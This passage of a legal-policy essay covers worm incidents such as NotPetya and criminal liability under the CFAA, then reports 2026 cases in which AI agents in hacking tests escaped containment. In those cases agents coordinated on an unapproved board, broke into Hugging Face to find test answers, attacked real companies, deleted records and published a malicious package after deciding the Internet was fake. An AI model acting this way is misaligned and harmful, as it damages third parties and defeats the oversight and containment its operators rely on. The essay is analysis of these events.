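These add up to $870 million. Merck borrowed the doses from a US government stockpile of children's vaccines, partly because the shutdown had left it unable to meet unexpectedly high demand. It later put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. That figure includes the cost of replacing computers and hiring security firms, according to SC Media. The two totals may differ partly because of different accounting rules, but Merck was also claiming on its insurance, which gave it a reason to count every loss it could.

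Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The Appellate Division ruled for Merck in May 2023 because it read the exclusion as requiring military action, and it placed the attack "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Experts who filed an *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2023) objected that the judges had ignored the realities of modern warfare. Their objection has some force because Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014. Merck eventually settled with its remaining insurers, as Proteus Cyber's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* reports. The court never had to decide who launched NotPetya or whether they had meant to hit Merck.

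### Where the harm fell

Most of the infected computers were in Ukraine. Maschmeyer puts Ukraine's share at 75 percent of targets, and Minárik, in *NotPetya (2017)*, puts it at 80 percent of affected systems. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the worm had disabled about 500,000 computers there. He based this estimate on the large firms he had helped to recover. If these figures are roughly right, the worm hit between 125,000 and 167,000 computers outside Ukraine, and Merck alone owned at least a quarter of those.

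Most of the financial losses probably fell outside Ukraine. Maschmeyer reports that NotPetya reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5 percent, which would be a little over $500 million. The usual figure for worldwide losses is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to WIRED in 2018.

The White House did not publish a breakdown of its $10 billion total, so outsiders can only check whether it is believable. Maersk and Merck together account for at most $1.7 billion. Skou said the worm had hit about 7,000 companies. If so, the others would have had to lose an average of about $1.2 million each to reach the total, which is plausible for firms rebuilding their networks but far from certain.

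If both estimates are about right, Ukraine bore about a twentieth of the cost. The comparison is rough because lost output and repair bills are different kinds of loss, but the damage outside Ukraine, which the attackers may not have planned, probably cost far more than the damage inside it.

Russian companies suffered too, including the oil producer Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and the bank Home Credit, according to the Appellate Division. Russia denied responsibility and pointed to its own infected computers, Fortune (2018) reported. That is a weak defence, because a worm that spreads over private connections can reach Russian firms with links to Ukraine no matter who launched it.

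### What the attackers chose

Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. The United States imposed sanctions in March, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call the group responsible Sandworm and also blame it for two power cuts in Ukraine, in 2015 and 2016.

The attackers clearly chose to destroy data in Ukraine. They delivered the worm on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, through software that few people outside the country had reason to install. The ransom demand was a disguise. Satter and colleagues report that it relied on a single email address, which stopped working almost immediately, and brought in only about $10,000. The Russian security company Kaspersky concluded from the code that the attackers could not have restored anyone's files.

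Unlike Morris, NotPetya's authors wrote their program to wreck the machines it infected, and they did not restrict it to machines in Ukraine. Releasing such a program seems to meet the CFAA's requirement of intentional damage, even if they expected it to stay in Ukraine. Similarly, a person who shoots at one man and kills another is usually still guilty of murder. The dispute about NotPetya's reach therefore probably matters less to its authors' guilt than to whether the threat of punishment could have made them more careful.

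### Miscalculation

Maschmeyer thinks the attackers lost control. He relies on the security company ESET, which concluded that they had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". A rehearsal may have misled them, because XData, another program they sent through the same M.E.Doc server in May, infected only 134 victims. The harm to Rosneft also suggests a mistake, since the Russian state owned the company and had no obvious reason to damage it.

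NotPetya did not search the Internet for new victims, which is the best sign of restraint in its code. Minárik thinks its authors probably kept it to internal networks to make the attack more targeted. If so, the limit worked as written, but it confined the worm to connected networks rather than to Ukraine. The authors may have assumed that those networks were mostly inside the country.

The attackers may have skipped searching the Internet because they had little to gain from it, rather than to limit the damage, since they already had a way into many Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc. ESET's conclusion is also an inference, because code can show how a worm spreads but rarely shows how far its authors expected it to go.

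### Indifference

Robert M. Lee, head of the security company Dragos, told Satter and colleagues within two days of the attack that whoever was behind it had been unconcerned about collateral damage, much of it in Russia. He inferred this from the result, before anyone had properly measured the damage.

Roel Schouwenberg, a security researcher writing in Vice, gives better evidence, although he favours a different explanation. He argues that the attackers were skilled, knew Ukraine well and had access to the accounting software for some time, so they would have known that some of its users were foreign. He found no sign that the attackers had tried to spare those users.

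The backdoor strengthens his argument because ESET found that it collected the official number that identifies each organisation registered in Ukraine. The attackers could have used these numbers to work out which customers were local offices of multinationals and left them out. However, they could not have known just from seeing that Merck had an office in Ukraine that 40,000 computers could be reached from it. They had the means to find out, but there is no public evidence that they tried.

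NotPetya's authors could also have made the worm check a computer's keyboard settings, as some criminal ransomware does, exiting if it finds Russian. Sparing computers with neither Ukrainian nor Russian settings would have protected most of Merck's and Maersk's machines, though not Rosneft's. Stuxnet's authors had restricted their payload far more precisely seven years earlier. The absence of any such check suggests that NotPetya's authors either didn't care about foreign victims or gave them very little thought.

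### A warning to foreign companies

Schouwenberg suspects that the damage abroad was partly the purpose of the attack. He suggests that NotPetya may have been a show of force, or a kind of economic sanction, against countries and companies that did business in Ukraine. Maschmeyer quotes a similar interpretation, that the message was "if you do business in Ukraine, bad things are going to happen to you".

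The list of foreign victims doesn't help to show whether the spread was a warning or a mistake. Many of them did business in Ukraine, which seems to fit the theory that it was a warning, but an accidental spread would have hit much the same companies. The worm started in Ukraine and travelled over private connections, so it could hardly have reached a company with no direct or indirect link to the country.

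Maschmeyer finds the theory plausible but sees little evidence for it. An effective signal needs a clear recipient and clear content, and experts have read several different messages into NotPetya. Russia also denied sending one. Schouwenberg himself argues that the attackers used the ransomware disguise and EternalBlue's link to the US National Security Agency to draw attention away from themselves. That would weaken a threat but not necessarily make it ineffective, because a company can learn that an office in Ukraine is a liability without knowing who attacked it.

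Schouwenberg accepts that nobody can prove the motive without access to the GRU's plans. On the public evidence, indifference combined with some miscalculation seems the most likely explanation. The attackers very probably knew that they would hit foreign companies' Ukrainian offices, and people with their skills must have realised that the worm could spread further, though how far it went may still have surprised them. In Model Penal Code terms, they were probably at least reckless about the damage abroad.

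### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer uses NotPetya to support a broader theory about covert operations, whether by spies or by hackers. Both work by secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system that someone else designed. He argues that this forces attackers to trade off three things:

- Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effects, counted from the start of preparation.
- Intensity combines how badly the operation harms each target with how many targets it harms.
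- Control is the attackers' power over the systems they have entered and over the effects they cause there.

Improving speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study their targets, so they make more mistakes. Attackers who want to do more harm need access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which takes longer and makes discovery more likely. Attackers who pursue both speed and intensity lose even more control. He calls this the subversive trilemma and tests it on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored groups.

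| Operation | Preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the system from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Engineers restored power in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Huge damage, much of it outside Ukraine |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, with reversible damage |

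NotPetya fits the theory well at first sight. Sandworm adapted existing ransomware in six months, far less time than it had spent on the power grid. It gave up the chance to cause physical damage in order to reach a very large number of victims, and the worm then spread to places that Sandworm may not have intended.

Whether NotPetya fits Maschmeyer's theory depends, however, on what the attackers wanted. He counts collateral damage as one sign of lost control. If the attackers didn't care about Merck, the damage there shows that they never tried to control the worm's reach, not that they tried and failed. His theory also implies that more control would have taken more time or reduced the worm's impact. But a keyboard check would have taken perhaps a day to write and would have spared few victims in Ukraine. Keeping NotPetya roughly within the region was probably much easier than confining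 Stuxnet's sabotage to one plant.

BadRabbit is weaker evidence than it seems, because its longer preparation can't all have gone into correcting NotPetya's mistakes. Maschmeyer attributes the extra time to the effort to control BadRabbit, but by his own dates Sandworm began work on it around September 2016, three months before starting on NotPetya.

Five operations against one country are also a small sample, and a theory that predicts some shortfall in speed, intensity or control is hard to refute. Healey (2022) disputes Maschmeyer's wider conclusion that such operations have limited strategic use, arguing that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) answers that the operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. The trade-off seems sound as a tendency. Morris and WannaCry's creators were also in a hurry, and both released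 worms with barely tested safeguards.

### Whether anyone learned restraint

Sandworm used BadRabbit in October 2017, four months after NotPetya. It infected victims who installed a fake software update from a website, and its encryption was reversible. According to an analysis Maschmeyer cites, these changes were an attempt to improve on earlier mistakes. If so, the attackers had learned to limit the damage but not to control who was hit, since 65 percent of the victims were in Russia.

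The clearest evidence of restraint comes from the Russian invasion of February 2022. Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, reported in *Defending Ukraine* that June that Russia had been careful to confine its wipers to specific network domains inside the country. These are groups of computers under common management, often belonging to a single organisation. The attackers were now choosing particular organisations to damage rather than releasing a worm through software that much of the country used.

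The restraint had exceptions. On the day of the invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat, which the European Union blamed on Russia, disabled modems in Ukraine and across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp describe NotPetya as the first in a series of Sandworm operations against Ukraine that seriously harmed third parties, which is hard to reconcile with a lesson learned in 2017.

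Deterrence might explain some of the change, because by 2022 Russian officers had seen colleagues named, sanctioned and charged. But BadRabbit came before these penalties, so they can't explain its design unless Sandworm anticipated them. The charges were also unlikely to lead to an arrest, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. By the time of the invasion, governments were imposing much heavier sanctions on Russia for the war, and a runaway worm might have added little to them.

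Sandworm also had practical reasons for restraint. The more computers a worm infects, the sooner somebody discovers it and finds a defence, which makes the attackers' methods harder to reuse. An army at war may want to choose which network fails and when, and to keep spying on the others. NotPetya had damaged Russian companies, which may have brought complaints from people the GRU had to listen to. The attackers may also have lacked another way in as good as M.E.Doc.

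Fear of escalation probably mattered more in 2022 than in 2017. A worm that shut down ports and factories in NATO countries could have drawn the alliance into the war, and Schouwenberg notes that NotPetya might have raised the question of collective defence if people had seen it as more than an attack on Ukraine. Such fear would also be a form of deterrence, but the threat would be retaliation against Russia rather than prison for the people who wrote the code. Microsoft could observe where the wipers went but not why, and the public evidence doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

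## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody at the companies seems to have wanted this, whereas the people who wrote NotPetya meant to attack somebody. The models were working as AI agents, which means they pursued a task by taking actions on computers over many steps, without a person directing each one.

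These incidents were intrusions, not worms, because the agents did not copy themselves from one computer to the next. They raise the same legal problem as a worm that escapes from a laboratory. The people responsible chose to run a test, and the break-in happened because the measures meant to keep the program away from outside systems failed. If Jake Williams was right about WannaCry, it escaped in much the same way, though the people who wrote it were planning a crime and the AI companies were not.

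### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks in which a model had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had intentionally left off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers.

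METR, which evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. OpenAI's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

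There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among them. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but had read online that the graders would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Whether anyone at OpenAI could be guilty of a crime depends on what people there knew at each stage. The August account gives these dates.

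| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the Internet without permission during training | One team saw this happen, and saw agents leaving messages for one another |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded an internal system until it failed | The security team opened an investigation and fixed the problems it found |
| By 8 July | Got back onto the Internet | Staff had rebuilt the system and resumed the hacking tests |
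| 11 to 12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's monitoring had not yet raised an alert |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect the agents to Hugging Face and disclose this |

In July OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". It did not disclose until August that one of its teams had seen agents on the Internet about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board, and nobody had yet understood what the Internet access meant for containment. The August disclosure makes the decision to resume testing look worse than it did in July, but it isn't clear that anyone who made the decision knew all the facts.

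### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

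All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Each test gave the model a made-up scenario and asked it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no Internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the machines online. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

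| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise |
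| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model published its package on PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into one of the company's databases. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the Internet were real. It then concluded that the Internet was not real, partly because it reasoned that a computer showing the year 2026 must be staged.

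Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 test, altering the evidence so that a simulation seemed less likely. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and "recklessness" in the models. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since that model continued in most reruns.

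If a person had done what Mythos 5 did, it would look like recklessness in the legal sense, or something worse. But nobody can prosecute a model, and its behaviour doesn't establish that anyone at Anthropic was reckless, since the company thought the test was offline.

### Meta, Google and government websites

One of Meta's models reached the Internet during a test and hacked a company, which Meta blamed on another misconfiguration, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Google made a similar disclosure in September.

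In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live Internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model Internet access and that it had no safeguards against hacking. The incident therefore didn't result from a failed barrier, and the testers took a more obvious risk than Anthropic did in its own four cases.

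Later targets included government websites. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. By October, OpenAI had also said that its models had accessed Australian government systems (Johnson, October 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

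### Who intended the access

Morris was guilty because he intended his worm to enter other people's computers, regardless of what he expected it to do there, whereas nobody at the AI companies appears to have intended their models to enter a stranger's computer. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

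The Justice Department's policy supports him, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's monitoring first raised an alert on 19 July, about a week after its agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Unless emails or messages show that somebody noticed earlier, a prosecutor would struggle to name a person who knew about the access while it was happening.

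Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment".

Ohm's comparison has some support in American law, because companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit on their behalf in the course of their work. Some of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and if an employee had written that, prosecutors could have used it as evidence of intent. But the comparison adds an employee with wrongful intent, which the actual case lacks. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, quotes a federal appeal court's view that a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".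 To convict OpenAI on Ohm's analogy, a court would have to accept that a program can have criminal intent and then treat the program as an employee.

Ohm seems to have recognised this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he told the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind, could limit the use of hacking laws. His comparison is stronger as an argument for changing the law than as evidence that OpenAI broke it.

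### The recklessness theory

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think the existing law may already be enough. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point out that section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA has a recklessness standard. They argue that a company could be consciously disregarding a known risk if it removes the safeguards from a model highly skilled at hacking and runs it on a system with some connection to the outside world. They cite Morris's case as one in which a program caused damage "without further direction from its creator".

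This describes the worm correctly but omits that Morris lost because he intended the access. Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Morris wrote his worm to enter any machine it could, whereas OpenAI's staff set their models to attack machines in a test. Even if the staff were careless about containment, that does not mean they intended a model to break into somebody else's computer.

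A second case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same weakness. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim under the Act over a remote software update that damaged a car's systems. Porsche didn't intend the damage, but it did intend to send the update to the car.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, discusses a more recent civil case involving an AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. The judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, though the order is on hold during an appeal. The judge did not treat the agent's independence as an obstacle. But Perplexity had built its browser to use accounts on sites like Amazon's, and Amazon alleged that the company continued after being told to stop.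 People at Perplexity had decided to enter Amazon's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have made such a decision.

Prosecutors could argue that the tests themselves show intention, because OpenAI and Anthropic instructed their models to break into computers and the models broke into the wrong ones. Courts can transfer a gunman's intention from the person he aimed at to the person he hit, but only if that intention was criminal. Breaking into a test machine with its owner's permission is lawful, so the companies were more like an archer who shoots at a practice target and hits a passer-by, who may have been criminally careless but did not intend to shoot anyone.

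Paragraph (a)(5)(A) would not help prosecutors, because it requires intentional damage. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act probably would not help either, because it requires the offender to know that the act is unauthorised, and a company running its own test would normally think it was authorised.

The recklessness theory would fit some similar cases, such as a company telling its agent to collect information from a competitor's private network, expecting no harm, and the agent crashing the network. Because the company intended the unauthorised access, a prosecutor would need to prove only that it was reckless about the damage for the five-year offence to apply. The theory also gets stronger as the instructions get vaguer. Lawyers at Alston & Bird suggest that if somebody gives a broad goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether a break-in was foreseeable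 enough to count as a knowing act. Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the model could look, but Anthropic also told the model in them that it was offline, which makes it hard to argue that anyone foresaw an attack on a real company.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But it protects the company only if the reasons for going ahead were good, and it could also help the prosecution, because a signed risk assessment is excellent proof that the company knew of the risk.

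### Repetition and knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told Johnson that the first company could say it did not know its product might act like this, but that companies can no longer say so after a second, third or fourth incident.

By this reasoning, when each break-in happened matters more than when the company announced it. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, months before OpenAI's, but nobody found it until August. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its four incidents probably happened when a company could still honestly be surprised. OpenAI's position is weaker, even though its incident became public first, because one of its teams had seen agents on the Internet in May.

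Knowing that a model can do something is also different from knowing that it will. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in for every 23,500 runs. If each run carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in over *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^n

| Test runs | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 percent |
| 1,000 | 4 percent |
| 10,000 | 35 percent |
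| 100,000 | 99 percent |

The figures are only illustrative, since four of the six runs repeated one test and the risk depended on a misconfiguration that Anthropic has since found. But they show why Kajunju's argument is hard to apply. Someone who starts a single run can reasonably expect nothing to happen, while a company that starts 100,000 without changing anything can be almost certain that something will. Similarly, a carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but nobody would say it intends those deaths.

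A risk that grows to 99 percent is clearly substantial enough for recklessness. Anthropic has since measured some of the risk directly by building a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in the simulation about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that these results may not predict how the models would behave on the real Internet. Still, a company that had such results and ran another poorly contained test could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

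Repetition can therefore turn negligence into recklessness fairly easily, but it doesn't supply the intention that the CFAA's damage offences require. Kajunju himself accepts that applying the Act to these hacks could be complicated. Lawyers might try to get around this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, discussed in Alston & Bird's briefing, under which courts can treat a person as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided confirming. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), however, the Supreme Court required the person to believe that the fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and said that recklessness was not enough. A manager who ordered staff not to check whether a test was online might meet that standard, but one who only failed to connect a report from May with an outage in July would not.

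### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The order was mainly meant to strengthen the government's own systems and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 4 of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people under the CFAA and similar statutes if they use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section expressly includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

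The order probably adds little criminal risk for a company whose test went wrong, although Cohen and colleagues think that the order and the incidents together expose companies to criminal risks that did not exist a few months earlier. An executive order cannot create a crime or remove the need to prove intent, and section 4 is about people who use AI to commit an existing offence. That section fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords much better than an engineer who believed the agent was confined to a test.

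FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. Tucker reports that by 24 September the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents, though Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened one in Congress.

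Former prosecutors disagree about whether the companies could be prosecuted. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might decide to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the hacks, and expected prosecutors to struggle to attribute an agent's intentions to its developer. Raj has the better argument on the wording of the CFAA's damage offences.

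### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to change that wording, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the CFAA to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

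*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. An operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute, including for conspiracy and attempt. Murphy said that executives of companies whose products cause damage might go to prison.

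Under the rule for developers, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a person intended the access, a requirement that now protects OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, so they knew that the models might be able to. A trial would be almost entirely about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors would probably quote Anthropic's published list of measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the Internet before a test and watching the logs as it ran.

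"Should have known" is a negligence standard. Two days before the bill appeared, Hawley had described a narrower plan, which Roll Call reported as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. Anthropic may well have been negligent, but its conduct would be hard to call reckless, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. The rule for operators, as 葉 describes it, seems narrower than Hawley's plan, because an operator who only suspected that an agent might do damage would not meet its requirement of knowledge.

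Most of the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were wary of regulation. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed that the US needed to stay ahead of China. Trump has also resisted stricter oversight, and on 29 September he had AI executives sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that voluntary promises would not be enough.

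Patel's more specific concern is that the government should not punish people for lawfully creating something that a criminal then takes and changes. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developers may know that the models can hack and that some users will remove the safeguards. A developer's liability would then depend on whether a court considered removable safeguards reasonable or worthless.

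Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". This objection is weaker, because Congress could write a neutral rule against releasing or running, without adequate containment, any program that can break into computers. That rule would cover a researcher's escaped worm as well as an AI agent.

Prison for negligence is harder to defend. The Mondaq article argues that constitutional due process generally requires some personal blame before a court can imprison someone, and that being in charge is not enough. It accepts that legislatures could lower the standard for some crimes to negligence. US food and drug law provides a precedent for executives, since a company officer can be guilty of a misdemeanour without knowing about the violation. A misdemeanour carries at most a year in prison, so this precedent supports modest penalties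 more than long sentences.

The bill could also make companies less willing to look for incidents and disclose them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and the victims it reached had not noticed anything. If careless testing had been a crime, its lawyers might have advised against searching so thoroughly or against publishing what it found. Congress could reduce this problem by treating companies more leniently if they report incidents promptly.

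### Suing instead of prosecuting

Ohm would rely more on civil law. He told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission could act against AI companies under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and that victims could sue under state law for negligence and similar wrongs. Suing under the CFAA is less useful because the victim must show that somebody violated the Act, which again raises the problem of proving intent. In California, companies generally can no longer avoid civil liability just by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

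Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their agents caused no matter how careful they had been.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Under the common law, the owner is usually liable for injuries the tiger causes even if the cage was locked, because keeping such a dangerous animal means choosing to put other people at risk. Under a similar rule, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew in May.

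## What the threat of punishment can reach when the spread was not chosen

Like the tiger's escape, nearly all the worms and AI incidents began with some kind of choice. The table lists that choice separately from the harm that no one seems to have chosen, along with the safeguard that failed and the act a court might punish.

| Case | What people chose | What they apparently did not choose | Safeguard that failed | Act a court could punish |
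|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC worm | Running it overnight on machines they had permission to use | Crashing 100 computers | Size limit | Probably none |
| Morris worm | Breaking into other people's computers | Overloading them | Reinfection check | The break-ins |
| MySpace worm | Altering strangers' profiles | Reaching a million profiles in a day | It had none | Introducing the worm |
| Stuxnet | Sabotaging Natanz by way of its contractors | Perhaps the number of other computers infected | Limits on copying | The break-ins and sabotage, in theory |
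| WannaCry | Building a worm to extort money | Perhaps the release itself | Perhaps the isolation of a test machine | Planning the attack, and the release if somebody chose it |
| NotPetya | Destroying data in Ukraine | Perhaps the scale of the damage abroad | It had none to spare foreign machines | The release |
| AI tests of 2026 | Testing how well models could hack | Breaking into outside systems | Containment, in most cases | Probably none under the CFAA |

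In five of the seven cases, someone chose to commit a crime before the spread went further than intended. The threat of punishment could have influenced that choice, so the open question is how much more an extra penalty for the unintended harm would deter. At Xerox PARC and in the AI tests, nobody chose to commit a crime, so any deterrence would have had to come from a penalty for the harm.

### The discount for an unlikely escape

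The economist Gary Becker gave the basic model of deterrence its modern form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of spending their time on something else. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y)

Here *Y* is what the offender gains, including any psychological satisfaction, *f* is the punishment converted into money, *p* is the chance of conviction, and *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome. A thief who fits this model knows that he is stealing and is unsure only about whether the police will catch him.

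The author of a worm, or a company testing a hacking model, is also unsure whether there will be anything to punish. Let *q* be the chance, as the author judges it, that the program escapes or spreads beyond the plan. Let *p* now be the chance of being caught if that happens. If the law imposes a penalty *S* only when the program escapes, then

felt threat = p × q × S

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *S* is five years in prison, and the program has a one-in-five chance of escaping. An author who knows this faces an expected punishment of half a year. An author who puts the chance at one in a hundred expects only 0.025 years, or about nine days. Trusting the safeguard too much makes the perceived threat twenty times smaller, even though the penalty and the policing are the same.

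If releasing the program is worth about five weeks in prison to its author, the threat of punishment is enough to stop the release when the author puts the chance of escape at 0.2, but not at 0.01. Underestimating the chance also makes precautions look less useful. Suppose two weeks of further testing would reduce the true chance from 0.2 to 0.05, cutting the expected punishment by four and a half months. An author who thinks the same testing would reduce the chance from 0.01 to 0.0025 expects to save only a week, and may well skip it.

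Several people in these cases seem to have made this mistake. Morris foresaw that extra copies could crash a machine but trusted his one-in-seven rule. Anthropic and Irregular believed their test machines were offline, so they presumably put the chance of a break-in on the Internet close to zero. When *q* is zero, the product is zero however large *S* is.

### Why a longer sentence corrects it badly

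Congress would have to raise the penalty from five years to a hundred for the overconfident author to perceive the full expected sentence of half a year. Nobody serves most of a hundred-year sentence, so it cannot be twenty times as frightening as a five-year one.

Such a penalty would also weigh most heavily on the wrong people, those who assess their programs honestly. An author who correctly judged the risk at one in five would now expect ten years in prison, while one who assumed that nothing could go wrong would still be the least deterred.

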